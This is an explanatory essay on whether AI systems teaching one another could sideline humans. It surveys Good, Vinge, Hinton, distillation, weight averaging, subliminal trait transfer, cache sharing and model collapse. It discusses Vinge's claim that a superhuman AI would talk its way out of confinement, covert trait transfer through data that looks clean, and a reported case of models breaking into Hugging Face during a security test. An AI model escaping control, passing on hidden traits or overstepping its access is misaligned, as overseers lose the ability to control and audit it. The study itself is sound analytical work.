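# Whether AI Systems Teaching One Another Could Make Humans Irrelevant or Lead to Separate Human and AI Societies

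## What the question asks and the terms it needs

An AI system can pass what it has learned to another AI system, often much faster than one person can teach another. Copying a trained system gives the copy everything the original had learned, whereas a surgeon with ten years' practice needs years to train each student. Some thinkers expect this difference to start a runaway process in which machines improve machines until human contributions no longer matter. Others expect people and AI systems to separate, each dealing mainly with their own kind. However impressive the teaching is, that alone does not show that either outcome would follow.

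The fear of being overtaken by machines is about as old as the computer. Alan Turing wrote in 1951 that machine thinking, once started, "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", and that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, puts the passage near the start of a timeline of such arguments.

### Models, agents and knowledge transfer

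A *model* is a trained AI system, such as a language model. Its behavior depends on its *weights*, the numbers inside a neural network that hold what the model has learned. A large model has billions of them. *Training* sets the weights. A program shows the network an example, measures how far its output is from the desired one, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this with the next example. The weights stop changing when training ends. The University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026), an article by Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter, describes the network that the public uses as "frozen in time".

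An *agent* is a model that acts over many steps with tools, memory or messages. Ordinary software runs the model in a loop. In each cycle, the software gives the model the goal and a record of what has happened so far, carries out the action the model produces, and adds the result to the record. The goal sits outside the model, as Riemer and Peter point out, so the software has to supply it every time. Because the record grows, an agent can do something at step fifty that it could not do at step one, even though its weights have not changed.

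*Knowledge transfer* here means any process by which what one AI system has learned changes what another can do. Examples include copying weights, training one model on another's answers, and one agent leaving a note for the next. If two models separately learn the same chemistry from the same textbook, no knowledge has transferred between them, even if they end up very similar.

### Good's argument and Vinge's claim

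The statistician I. J. Good (1965) gave the classic account of the runaway process in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. His reasoning has the following steps.

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
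4. An "intelligence explosion" would then follow and leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Good also thought that someone would more likely than not build such a machine in the twentieth century. No one did, but the argument doesn't depend on the date.

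Step 3 is more secure than it may look. Chalmers (2010) argues in *The Singularity* that a machine better than people at designing machines can design a better machine than people can. If people designed the first machine, it can therefore design one better than itself. The argument has a gap at step 4, because each machine could be better than the last and the total improvement could still be small. A machine that can design a successor also might not do so, and Chalmers covers this with the qualification "absent defeaters". Defeaters are whatever stops intelligent systems from using their capacity, whether a disaster, a lack of inclination, or deliberate prevention.

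The proviso about docility in step 5 is easy to miss, and Chalmers' quotation of the passage stops just before it. It qualifies only the claim about the last invention. The explosion in step 4 would happen whether or not the machine was docile, but docility determines whether people benefit from it. Good (1959) had been plainer about this a few years earlier, in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*. He expected machines to take over all the problems of science and technology, so that people would no longer need to work, and left open whether the result would be a utopia or the extermination of the human race. He thought it important to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

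In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) argued that a machine of the sort Good described would not be docile, and would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and added, "Shortly after, the human era will be ended." He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, a period that has not yet ended. He called the event the Singularity and defined it as "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". "Models" here means people's working theories of the world, not neural networks.

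On Vinge's account, the human era is the period in which human intelligence drives events, and it could end without humans dying out. He listed physical extinction as one possibility among several, and the best outcome he could imagine was that people would become their own successors. He thought nobody could prevent the era from ending, because every advance in automation brings such a military, economic or even artistic advantage that banning it only ensures that someone else gets there first. He also thought confinement would fail, because a mind running a million times faster than its keepers would eventually think of "helpful advice" that incidentally set it free. These are thought experiments, and Vinge offered no measurements for them. If his prediction failed, he expected that hardware progress would level off because people could not automate the design work behind it, leaving very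 powerful machines that never "wake up".

Good's five steps do not mention sharing between machines, and they need only one machine that designs one successor. Vinge expects superhuman minds to communicate at bandwidths far above speech and to copy and merge pieces of themselves, but he describes this as a feature of the world after the Singularity, not as its cause. The idea that sharing might be the main cause is best known today from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks.

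### Three terms that people run together

*Recursive self-improvement* means AI helping to build better AI, which then helps to build better AI still. An *intelligence explosion* is recursive self-improvement strong enough that progress keeps accelerating without more human effort.

Recursive self-improvement can happen without an explosion. Suppose a company scores its models on a fixed scale, and its current model scores 100. That model helps engineers build a successor that scores 120, which helps build one that scores 130, and so on. The models come a year apart, and each gain is half the size of the last. This is recursive self-improvement, because every model is better than the one before and helps build the next. But the scores never reach 140, and by the tenth year an outsider would struggle to notice any improvement.

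Chalmers describes a case in which the waiting times halve instead of the gains. He calls it a speed explosion and traces it to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. Machines design faster processors, which speed up the designers, and speed doubles after two years, then after one more, then after six months, and so on. The waiting times add up to four years, and within that time speed passes every finite level, though Chalmers notes that physical limits would stop the process well before that. The halving series is the same as in the company's case, but it leads to a ceiling when the gains halve and to a runaway when the waiting times do.

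"Accelerating" also needs care. Thorstad (2024) points out in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that growth at a constant percentage speeds up in absolute terms but not in relative ones, and can be slow. At 2 per cent a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold. If it doubled every two years, it would take twenty. People who write about an intelligence explosion usually mean something steeper. In a model that Thorstad takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months, and approaches infinity at 18. Evidence that AI progress compounds is not enough to establish growth of this kind.

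*Singularity* is the loosest of the three terms. Chalmers finds that people use it for rapid technological change with unpredictable consequences, for Good's intelligence explosion, and for a literal divergence to infinity; he uses it for Good's explosion. In *The Singularity Controversy*, Eden (2016) argues that the careful accounts all combine acceleration, a break in history and superintelligence, but that they describe two very different events, one in which machines become superintelligent and one in which enhanced humans do. Vinge allowed for both, so a singularity by his definition could come through brain implants, without any machine designing another. And if Good's docile machine were built and people kept control of what followed, there would be an intelligence explosion without the loss of control that many writers consider part of a singularity. Because the word has so many meanings,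 it is best used only to report the claims of those who use it.

### The chain from sharing to the two endings

To get from machines that teach one another to humans who no longer matter, or who live apart, takes four claims.

1. AI systems share knowledge better than people do.
2. Sharing produces improvement.
3. Improvement speeds up further improvement.
4. Humans then become irrelevant, or humans and AI systems live apart.

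Each claim could be true while the next is false. Perfect copying would give a thousand machines what one has learned, but the best of them might be no better than before, just as cloning a hospital's average doctor would add doctors without improving the medicine they practice. Sharing might produce gains that then shrink, as in the company's case above. And AI progress might keep accelerating while people still own the machines, write the laws and decide what the machines are for, because the fourth claim concerns power and institutions at least as much as intelligence.

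Uncertainty also compounds when an argument depends on several claims. Someone who gave each of the four claims an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones held, would give all four together about a 41 per cent chance. These numbers are made up, and the result would not be the chance of human irrelevance in any case, because humans could become irrelevant in other ways, such as through Good's lone machine.

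*Irrelevance* here means that outcomes in some domain no longer depend on what humans contribute. The domain has to be named each time, because human clerks could become irrelevant to the pricing of insurance while human voters still decided who governs. *Separation* means that humans and AI systems each deal mainly with their own kind, in language, trade, law or territory.

Other outcomes are possible besides these two endings. People and machines might merge, as in the futures of Vinge's successors and Eden's enhanced humans, and Chalmers discusses people who upload their minds. Good and Vinge both list extinction. Progress might level off, or people might stay in charge of very capable machines, which Good's proviso was meant to secure. The two endings could also occur together. A human society could live separately, with its own courts, shops and schools, and be irrelevant to a neighboring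 economy run by AI systems because it had too little to do with them to influence it.

### The claim that it has already happened

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told the Relentless podcast in July 2026, "We are now, like, in the singularity." Fortune (2026) reported that he did not think this meant the end of the world. According to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*, Elon Musk has been saying since January that we are in the singularity, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind puts humanity in its "foothills".

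Altman and Vinge use "singularity" in different senses. The Indian Express' *Sam Altman says humanity already in the singularity, warns of AI authoritarianism* reports that Altman describes an exponential curve with no single tipping point. It also recalls a June 2025 essay in which he declared that "we are past the event horizon" and predicted that robots doing physical tasks would be commonplace by 2027. Vinge's singularity is a point beyond which forecasts fail. Altman says we are already in the singularity but still makes dated forecasts, so he is using the word in Chalmers' loose sense of fast and surprising change, and in that sense he may well be right.

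Riemer and Peter replied on 31 July, in the University of Sydney article, that he is wrong because today's systems neither improve themselves nor surpass human intelligence. On improvement, they argue that a model's weights do not change while it runs. Days before the podcast, OpenAI had disclosed that its models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a security test, and Riemer and Peter write that those models were the same afterwards as before. They are right about the weights but miss Good's argument, which requires only that a machine design a better machine, not that it rewrite itself while running. They acknowledge that models now generate training data and write code for the systems around them, but argue, more convincingly, that people still start and run every such process.

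They answer the point about surpassing humans by saying that no single scale of intelligence covers both humans and AI, since AI far exceeds people at some tasks and fails at others that any child can do. Chalmers had already conceded that his version of the argument assumes a measure of intelligence that applies to both humans and machines. The chain above does not need such a measure, because it only requires AI systems to get better at making AI systems, and they could do that while remaining very bad at many other tasks.

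Axios reports that humans still select the research goals, validate the results and oversee the computing infrastructure. It says the industry has not reached full recursive self-improvement, which it defines as AI repeatedly helping to build more powerful successors with minimal human guidance. It also reports that Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, says its model Claude already helps to build more powerful AI and could soon automate nearly all AI research and engineering.

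## How one AI system passes knowledge to another

The argument's first claim is that AI systems share knowledge better than people do. They can share it in several ways, which differ a lot in how much knowledge they transfer and in what the two systems must have in common. Some methods change the receiving model's weights, so the knowledge stays in the model. Others only give the model extra material to work with, and the effect ends when that material is removed.

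### Copying weights

The simplest way to pass on knowledge is to copy a file. A trained model consists of its weights and a program that arranges them into a network of a particular shape, called its *architecture*. Anyone who has both can run the model on another machine, and the copy will do what the original does, with everything it learned in training.

An agent that has spent a week on a project keeps its findings in its record, so a copy of its weights alone would start the project from scratch. Copying also overwrites the receiving model's weights. If one copy of a model has had extra training in tax law and another in chemistry, writing the first over the second leaves two copies with the tax training and loses the chemistry training.

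Engineers can partly avoid this by training a small set of add-on weights for each task and leaving the rest of the model unchanged. Soltoggio, Ben-Iwhiwhu and colleagues (2024), in *A collective AI via lifelong learning and sharing at the edge*, note that agents built on the same language model could share these add-ons. An add-on generally won't work on a different model because it depends on the weights it was trained with.

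### Averaging updates across copies

Engineers can also combine what many copies learn while they are still learning it. All the copies start with the same weights. Each works through different examples and computes a *gradient*, a list with one number per weight that gives how fast the error would rise if that weight went up. Every copy then makes the same change:

w ← w − η·(1/N)Σgᵢ

Here w is the full list of weights, and the arrow means "becomes". N is the number of copies, gᵢ is the gradient from copy i, and Σ adds up the gradients from all N copies, so (1/N)Σgᵢ is their average. The learning rate η (eta) is a small positive number that sets the step size. The minus sign is there because moving against the gradient lowers the error.

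Suppose three copies share a weight of 0.50 and compute gradients of 0.2, 0.4 and −0.3 for it, with a learning rate η of 0.1. The average gradient is 0.1, so the weight becomes 0.49 in all three copies. The third copy's examples alone would have raised the weight, but the other two gradients outweighed its own, and averaging loses this kind of disagreement.

Google was already working this way more than a decade ago. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) describes an image classifier that had trained for about six months on 100 million labeled images. Many replicas processed different batches, sent their gradients to a central server and got new weights back, without waiting for one another. In *federated learning*, which Soltoggio and colleagues review, phones or hospitals compute updates on their own data and send only the updates, which helps keep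 the data private.

Copies of a network can share what they learn by averaging their weights only if they have the same architecture and their weights stay close throughout training. Networks trained separately may store the same knowledge in different places, so the weight at a given position can do a different job in each. Averaging those weights would mix unrelated values.

When the copies update in sync and their batches are the same size, the averaged gradient is exactly what one copy would have computed from all the batches together. Ten thousand copies therefore learn only what one machine could have learned from the same data, but they learn it far sooner. Ignoring communication time, one machine would need more than eight hundred years to do what ten thousand machines do in a month.

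### Distillation

Models with different architectures cannot average their weights, but one can learn to imitate the other. In this process, called *distillation*, the student model trains on the teacher's outputs, ideally on the probabilities the teacher gives to every possible answer.

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean use a picture of a BMW to explain why the teacher's probabilities help the student. A good classifier will hardly ever mistake the BMW for a garbage truck, but that mistake is still many times likelier than mistaking it for a carrot. The teacher's probabilities include this difference, which the label "BMW" leaves out, so the student can learn something about trucks and carrots from a picture that shows neither.

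The difficulty is that these probabilities are tiny. A network first computes a score zᵢ for each answer and then turns the scores into probabilities:

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

T is the *temperature*, normally 1. Suppose, with made-up scores, that the teacher gives 10 to "BMW", 4 to "garbage truck" and 1 to "carrot". At T = 1 the probabilities are 99.74, 0.25 and 0.01 per cent, and the last two barely affect training. At T = 5 they become 68, 21 and 11 per cent. The order is the same, but now the student has something to learn from. It trains to make the following loss as small as possible:

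L = (1 − λ)·T²·H(p, q) + λ·H(y, q′)

In the first term, p is the teacher's probabilities and q the student's, both at the high temperature. H(p, q) = −Σpᵢ log qᵢ is the *cross-entropy*, which is smallest when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. In the second term, y is the correct label, if known, and q′ is the student's probabilities at temperature 1. λ, between 0 and 1, divides the weight between the two terms. Hinton and colleagues generally got the best results with much less weight on the correct labels than on the teacher's probabilities. The factor T² compensates for the higher temperature, which shrinks the first term's gradients by a factor of about T².

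"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" describes an experiment in which a small network learned to recognize handwritten digits with help from a large one. The large network made 67 errors on the test set, and the small one made 146 when trained without help. When the small network also had to match the large one's probabilities for each digit, it made 74. In a further test, the small network's training examples included no 3s. It still recognized 98.6 per cent of the 3s in the test set, after a correction for its general bias against answering "3". It had learned about 3s from the probabilities the large network assigned to "3" when shown other digits.

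Distillation can also combine models that trained separately, which averaging cannot do. The same researchers trained ten speech recognition networks from different starting points and distilled their combined predictions into one network. A single network trained normally classified 58.9 per cent of sound frames correctly, the ten together classified 61.1 per cent, and the distilled network classified 60.8 per cent.

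The teacher and student must choose from the same set of answers. For language models, this means sharing all or many of their *tokens*, the words and pieces of words into which they divide text. The student learns only how the teacher behaves on the examples used, and a student that is too small cannot match even that behavior.

### Synthetic data

A student model without access to the teacher's probabilities can still train on text the teacher writes. The two models then need only a language in common. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used a model with 32 billion weights to write documents that presented a certain animal as people's favorite. They trained a model two hundred times smaller on those documents, and it acquired the preference.

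Written text records the words the teacher produced, including its mistakes, but omits the probabilities of all the words it might have produced. In other experiments, Tang and colleagues found that students picked up a preference in fewer training steps from the teacher's probabilities than from its written output.

### Subliminal learning

Synthetic data can also pass on traits that nobody intended it to. Cloud and colleagues, whose experiment Tang and colleagues build on, gave a teacher model a preference for an animal and had it generate training data. They filtered out every explicit reference to the animal, and in one version the data contained only sequences of numbers. Student models trained on the data still acquired the preference. Cloud and colleagues called this *subliminal learning*.

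Cloud and colleagues' explanation depends on the teacher and student starting from the same model. The teacher is that model with a small change to its weights, which slightly alters everything it produces, including numbers. A student that starts from the same model and learns to reproduce those numbers tends to shift its weights in the same direction, so it also picks up some of the teacher's preference. They proved a version of this under certain conditions, and found no transfer between models that started from different weights.

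Chauhan and Shah (2026), in *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment*, studied where in a digit-classifying network a teacher's traits pass to a student. Their student trained on random noise and still inherited the teacher's ability to recognize digits, but only if the two had started from the same weights. Because they shared the weights that turn internal features into answers, matching the teacher's answers forced the student to develop similar features. The transfer disappeared when the researchers froze the student's input weights, but remained intact when they froze the output weights.

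However, the teacher and student do not strictly need a shared start. Tang and colleagues ran thousands of number experiments with small language models from the Pythia family, most of them with 160 million weights. They compared each student with control students trained on numbers from a teacher without the preference.

| What teacher and student shared | Runs in which the student beat every control | Median gain in those runs |
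|---|---|---|
| The same fully trained starting model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Initial random weights, but not the order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of training data, but not initial weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

The gain is the increase in the probability that the student names the animal. Even in the last row, 5,010 runs beat every control. By chance, more than 586 would do so only one time in twenty. The effect therefore also occurs between unrelated models, but it is typically more than forty times weaker than between identical ones.

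The advantage of starting from the same model also depends on what the student learns from. When students learned from the teacher's probabilities instead of the numbers it generated, Tang and colleagues found no consistent benefit from using the same model for both. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports no benefit in any of eight configurations. It also reports transfer even into a model with a different architecture and training data.

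Part of the effect may come simply from how often the teacher produces each number. Tang and colleagues counted these frequencies, then drew numbers at random to match them. The random lists kept between 40 and 92 per cent of the effect in Pythia models, but 5 to 36 per cent in OLMo, another model family. Earlier researchers who shuffled the numbers produced by larger, chat-trained models found that little of the effect survived.

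The experiments mostly used small models with harmless preferences for animals, trees and colors. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after training long enough to damage the student's general language ability. Still, the results show that someone who reads a teacher's output and finds nothing wrong cannot be sure what a student will learn from it.

### Shared notes and skill files

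Agents can also pass on knowledge without any training. One agent writes a note, and the software puts it into another agent's input. A *skill file* is a more permanent version of such a note. It holds a page of instructions, sometimes with ready-made code, and the software loads it whenever a task needs it. If an agent takes an hour to discover that a company's tests fail unless the database starts first, one line in a skill file can save the next agent that hour.

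To use a note written by another agent, an agent must share a language with the writer and have the tools the note mentions. Anything the writer cannot put into words is lost. Reading the note does not change the reader's weights, so without it the same agent will make the old mistake again. Soltoggio and colleagues describe a related method in which robots add dangerous actions to a shared data set, so that each serious mistake need happen only once.

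*Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation* (2026) states that in every deployed system where AI agents communicate, they exchange information only as natural-language text, because text is the only representation that all models share. *Dual-Cache Latent Space Communication between Heterogeneous Language Models* (2026) makes the same observation.

### Sharing internal states

Writing and reading text takes time and discards most of what the first model computed, so researchers have tried to pass on the computation itself. When a language model reads a passage, it computes two lists of numbers for every token at every layer, a *key* and a *value*. When the model processes a later token, it uses the keys to find the earlier tokens that matter and takes information from their values. It stores these lists in a *key-value cache* so that it doesn't have to process the passage again for each new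 token.

In *Cache-to-Cache*, Fu, Min and colleagues (2025) built a way to send this cache from one model, the sharer, to another, the receiver. Both models process the same question. The software matches up their tokens and pairs their layers, starting from the last. A small extra network, the fuser, translates the sharer's cache into the receiver's format and adds the result to the receiver's own cache. A gate at each layer controls whether the result is added. Training changes only the fuser, not the two language models, and each pair of models needs its own fuser.

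In one test, the receiver had 0.6 billion weights and the sharer had 0.5 billion. The receiver answered 39.2 per cent of a set of science questions correctly on its own, 44.0 per cent with written advice from the sharer, and 52.6 per cent with the sharer's cache. Using the cache took less than half as long as using written advice. On another test, the sharer took 1.3 seconds to write its advice, while fusing the caches took 0.09 seconds.

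But little of that gain came from the other model. When Fu and colleagues trained the receiver directly on the same data, with no sharer, it scored 45.8 per cent. When the sharer was a copy of the receiver, the score was 50.6 per cent. Using a different model as the sharer therefore added 2 of the 13.4 points, and 2 or fewer on each of the three other tests. The models that exchanged text had no comparable training, so the comparison makes text look worse than it should.

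Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026), in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, tested the same question more directly by checking whether the receiver uses what is in the cache. They began with a system in which copies of one model pass caches to each other. The sender saw four made-up facts about nonsense words, and the receiver had to answer a question about them that it could not answer alone. The results show that caches can carry knowledge very accurately. A model with 8 billion weights got all 500 questions right in each of three runs when it received the right cache, but only about a quarter right, as it would by guessing among four options, when the cache held irrelevant facts.

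On standard benchmarks, however, where the receiver could work out the answers alone, giving it the cache from a different question made almost no difference. On a medical test, blanking the cache lowered the score by 14.7 points, but swapping it for the wrong one lowered the score by only 0.4, so the receiver needed a well-formed cache but the cache's subject hardly mattered. Cheng and colleagues also ran their private-facts test on the fuser released with *Cache-to-Cache* and detected no transfer of the specific facts. This is a harsh test of the fuser, since Fu and colleagues designed it for two models that read the same input.

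Later systems address this. *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) trains a translator that also works when the receiver has not seen the sender's input. In that setting it beat both text and *Cache-to-Cache* in 33 of 36 combinations of task and model pair, though all the models belonged to one family. Khare (2026), in *Think Before You Speak*, blends the two caches without training and reports gains of up to 8.6 points over the receiver alone. *Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation*, however, reports that reusing caches across models without training repeatedly fails. Cheng and colleagues' results with swapped caches also show that a gain over one model working alone does not mean that specific knowledge was transferred.

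For now, sharing internal states works most reliably between copies of the same model. *Agent Primitives* (2026) restricts its experiments to such copies for this reason. Different models need a translator, or a blend that happens to work. People also cannot read what the models exchange, because a cache contains only numbers.

### Hinton's argument about bandwidth

Geoffrey Hinton thinks these differences between machines and people matter enormously. His argument in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* starts from hardware. A digital computer follows its instructions exactly, so the same model can run on many machines and outlast all of them. Hinton calls such a model immortal. A brain is analog, and its connections suit the quirks of its own cells. They would be useless in another brain, so what a person has learned dies with the person. Hinton calls this mortal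 computation, and thinks its very low energy use is an advantage.

Mortal systems, such as human brains, can share knowledge only through slow distillation, in which the pupil tries to mimic the teacher's outputs. Digital copies of a model can learn from thousands of different data sets and share what they learn by averaging their weight changes. Hinton told a conference in 2023, "Whenever one [model] learns anything, all the others know it" (Brown, *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*). He concludes that digital computation is probably far better than biology at acquiring knowledge, and that digital systems may soon be much more intelligent than people.

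Hinton supports this with numbers that vary from talk to talk. Stellar Moments' *Geoffrey Hinton* (2026), a summary of his January 2026 lecture in Hobart, says a sentence carries about 100 bits while two digital agents can share a billion, ten million times as many. CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage* quotes an interview in which he said that copies with a trillion connections exchange "of the order of a trillion bits".

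The ratio is even larger if one counts whole weights. A trillion weights of 16 bits each contain 16 trillion bits, the equivalent of 160 billion sentences of 100 bits each. The blog post *Does Biological Intelligence Have Any Advantages Over Digital Intelligence?* puts human communication at 39 to 60 bits a second. At that rate, a person would have to talk without a break for 8,500 to 13,000 years to convey as many bits as the weights contain. A network link that carries 10 billion bits a second would transfer the weights in 27 minutes.

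But the number of bits sent doesn't measure how much the receiver learns. Sending the same file twice moves another 16 trillion bits and teaches the receiver nothing new. A sentence like "the bridge is closed" can change a driver's whole route in 100 bits, because the driver already knows about bridges, roads and rivers. Tang and colleagues found something similar in machines, where a few hundred distinct texts, each used many times, passed on about 90 per cent as much of a preference as 20,000 did.

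A better measure is how long the receiver takes to learn to do what the sender can do. Copying is still much faster by that measure, since it takes minutes and training a surgeon takes years. Hinton is right about copies, though the ratio of bits greatly exaggerates the difference.

Hinton's argument is weaker for AI systems in general. Averaging requires identical architectures and a coordinated training run, which rival companies' models don't share. They have to teach each other through outputs, the method Hinton considers slow in people, although machines use it faster. In Fu and colleagues' test, the small model giving advice wrote 80 tokens in 1.3 seconds, many times the speed of human speech.

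Most deployed models do not learn from use, because their weights stay fixed after training. Hinton's remark that all the copies know what one has learned is therefore true during training, but not of the copies that answer the public's questions. If one of those copies finds a better way to repair a program, the others will not learn it unless someone saves the answer in a shared note or in the training data for the next model.

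In the LessWrong forum post *Hinton*, the gears to ascension (2023) doubts that analog knowledge is as mortal as Hinton suggests. Someone might scan an analog chip, build an imperfect copy and then correct it by distillation, which could bring the copy closer to the original than distillation alone. Nobody has done anything like this with a human brain, so Hinton's contrast still holds for people.

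### The proposal for a collective AI

Soltoggio and colleagues want to remove the division between training and use. They propose a "collective AI" of many separate units that keep learning while in use and share what they learn, with no central authority. A unit might be a robot, a satellite or a hospital device that does its own computing. Each would have to combine what it learns with what it receives from other units, use old knowledge to learn new tasks faster, request and send specific pieces of knowledge, and coordinate these activities with the other units.

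AI systems could exchange examples, task descriptions, all or part of their weights, symbols, or whole learning methods. Examples work well between systems with different models, but they take up bandwidth and can expose private data. Weights are more compact but usually work only between systems with matching models. A system could broadcast each discovery, but this might flood a large group with repetition. It could instead request knowledge only when needed, but it might then miss useful knowledge it had no reason to request.

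Parts of this already existed at the time. In one system, agents that learn by trial and error request *masks* from one another, which select the parts of a network that matter for a given task. An agent can combine several masks to handle a new task, but all the agents must have the same underlying network. In other systems, units that learn to find anatomical landmarks in medical scans share selected examples with one another.

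Most cache-sharing systems built since then make the exchange faster and richer but leave the receiving model's weights unchanged, so it accumulates nothing from one task to the next. Deployed agents, which exchange text, can accumulate notes, and in that limited sense they come closer to the proposal. The continual learning that Soltoggio and colleagues consider essential remains hard, because a network that trains on new tasks tends to forget old ones and because learning on the device takes extra memory and computing power.

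They also expect the benefit of sharing to have a limit. A group of agents should learn a fixed set of tasks sooner than a single agent. Once the group has learned them all, though, its lead may shrink, because the single agent keeps learning and the group has nothing left to share.

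## Whether a student model can outgrow its teacher

Copying, averaging and imitation spread knowledge between AI systems. The second claim in the chain is that this sharing also improves them. Perfect copying can raise every model to the best one's score, but no higher.

### Pooling different experience

Sharing can raise the best score when the models have learned different things. For example, one hospital's model might have learned that a drug raises the level of an enzyme, and another hospital's model that this enzyme breaks down a second drug. Neither model could flag the risk of prescribing the two drugs together. A model with both facts could infer, without a new experiment, that the first drug weakens the second.

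Pooling also cancels out mistakes. If three models are each right 70 per cent of the time and err independently, their majority vote is right 78 per cent of the time. If they always made the same mistakes, the vote would still be right only 70 per cent of the time. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean gained accuracy by combining ten speech networks, and the network they distilled from the ten kept most of the gain.

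These gains stop once the models have combined all their knowledge. If they then keep training only on one another's output, they can get worse.

### Model collapse

*Model collapse* is the loss of variety and accuracy that can occur when each model in a series trains on its predecessor's output. A simple example uses a normal distribution, or bell curve. Its mean and its variance (the average squared distance from the mean) describe it completely.

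Start with a bell curve of variance σ² and draw M random samples from it. Then throw the old curve away and fit a new one to the samples by *maximum likelihood*, which means choosing the mean and variance that make those samples most probable. The new mean is the samples' average, x̄, and the new variance is

s² = (1/M)·Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²

On average this is slightly too small. The samples' average squared distance from the true mean is σ², but the formula measures distance from x̄, which always lies at the center of the samples. The expected squared gap between x̄ and the true mean is σ²/M, and the fitted variance falls short by exactly that amount:

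E[s²] = σ² − σ²/M = (1 − 1/M)·σ²

The next generation starts from the smaller variance and shrinks it again, so after n generations the expected variance is (1 − 1/M)ⁿ·σ². With M = 100, the expected variance falls by 1 per cent each generation. About 37 per cent of it remains after 100 generations, and less than 1 per cent after 500.

The standard correction for this bias is to divide by M − 1 instead of M. *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models* (2023) notes that the expected variance then stays constant. But *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) proves that even with this correction and at least three samples per generation, the variance of the fitted curve goes to zero with probability one. Both results hold because a few runs with enormous variance keep the average up. Similarly, if a gambler's money grows or shrinks by half on each toss of a fair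 coin, the expected amount never changes. But a win and a loss together leave 75 per cent of the money, so almost every long game ends near zero.

Rare words are the most likely to be lost when one model learns from another's text. If a word makes up one in a thousand of the words a model writes, a sample of 1,000 words has about a 37 per cent chance of missing it entirely. A successor that copied the word frequencies of a sample without it would never use the word, and neither would any later generation. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, give the general rule for such resampling. They measure diversity as the chance that two random draws differ, and each generation of N samples multiplies it, on average, by 1 − 1/N. They add that this rule describes pure resampling, not the training of neural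 networks in general.

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2024) made the problem widely known. It suggested that machine-written text could fill the web, so that each new model would learn from worse material than the last.

### Keeping the original data

The bell-curve example collapses because each generation's data replaces the old data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when the old data is kept. They trained series of small language models, with 9 to 125 million weights, on simple children's stories. The error on unseen stories rose with every generation when each model's stories replaced the previous data, but stayed level or fell when the new stories were added to the old ones.

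The larger data set was only part of the explanation. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues replaced the old stories with an equally large and growing set of purely generated ones, the models still got worse, though more slowly. Older AI models had written the "original" stories too, so the protection came from having a fixed reference that later errors could not overwrite. This protection was weaker for image models, which still got slowly worse when trained on an accumulating set of faces and stopped producing details such as glasses.

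*Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2026) quantifies the difference for bell curves fitted to a growing pool of real and generated samples that can't be told apart. If the pool starts with 100 real samples, the paper's bound implies that the expected variance never drops below 98 per cent of the true value, however much generated data is added. If each round's generated data replaces the earlier data instead, the expected variance falls to 37 per cent of the true value after 100 rounds.

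Staying near the truth is easier than converging on it, which takes a continuing supply of real data. If every round adds the same number of samples, and a share rₜ of those in round t is real, Turgeman and Tirer's condition amounts to

r₁/1 + r₂/2 + r₃/3 + … = ∞

A constant 1 per cent share of real data meets the condition, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. A share that falls like 1/√t shrinks too fast to meet it. Even when the condition is met, convergence can be very slow. Once more than half of each batch is generated, the fitted mean approaches the true mean more slowly, and the speed falls toward zero as the share of real data does. Filtering out machine-written text is therefore still worthwhile.

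*Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* reports that successive learners trained on generated data can make that data more structured until it stabilizes, instead of degrading it. The result covers only a simplified kind of network.

Model collapse is therefore a weaker objection to self-improvement than it seemed in 2024, because developers can avoid it by keeping their old data. But avoiding collapse only preserves what the original data contained. A model that matched human writing perfectly would write as well as people do and make the same mistakes.

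### What lets a loop climb

Zenil and colleagues show why imitation alone does not push a student model to surpass its teacher. A student that learns only from its teacher's output is trained to minimize cross-entropy, which is lowest when the two models' probabilities match, so the best possible student by this standard is an exact copy. Real students do differ from their teachers, but nothing in the loss makes those differences improvements.

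A student can outperform its teacher if its training uses an *outside signal*, meaning a check on correctness that the model does not produce itself, such as a proof checker, an experiment or a human judgment. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem in one attempt out of ten. A program collects a thousand attempts, discards the 900 that fail the check, and trains a student on the other 100. The student still imitates the teacher, but only its successes, so if it learns them well it will succeed more than one time in ten.

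This works best when answers are easier to check than to find. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone can confirm in seconds that 83 × 97 is correct. For problems like this, a mediocre solver and a reliable checker can together produce excellent training data.

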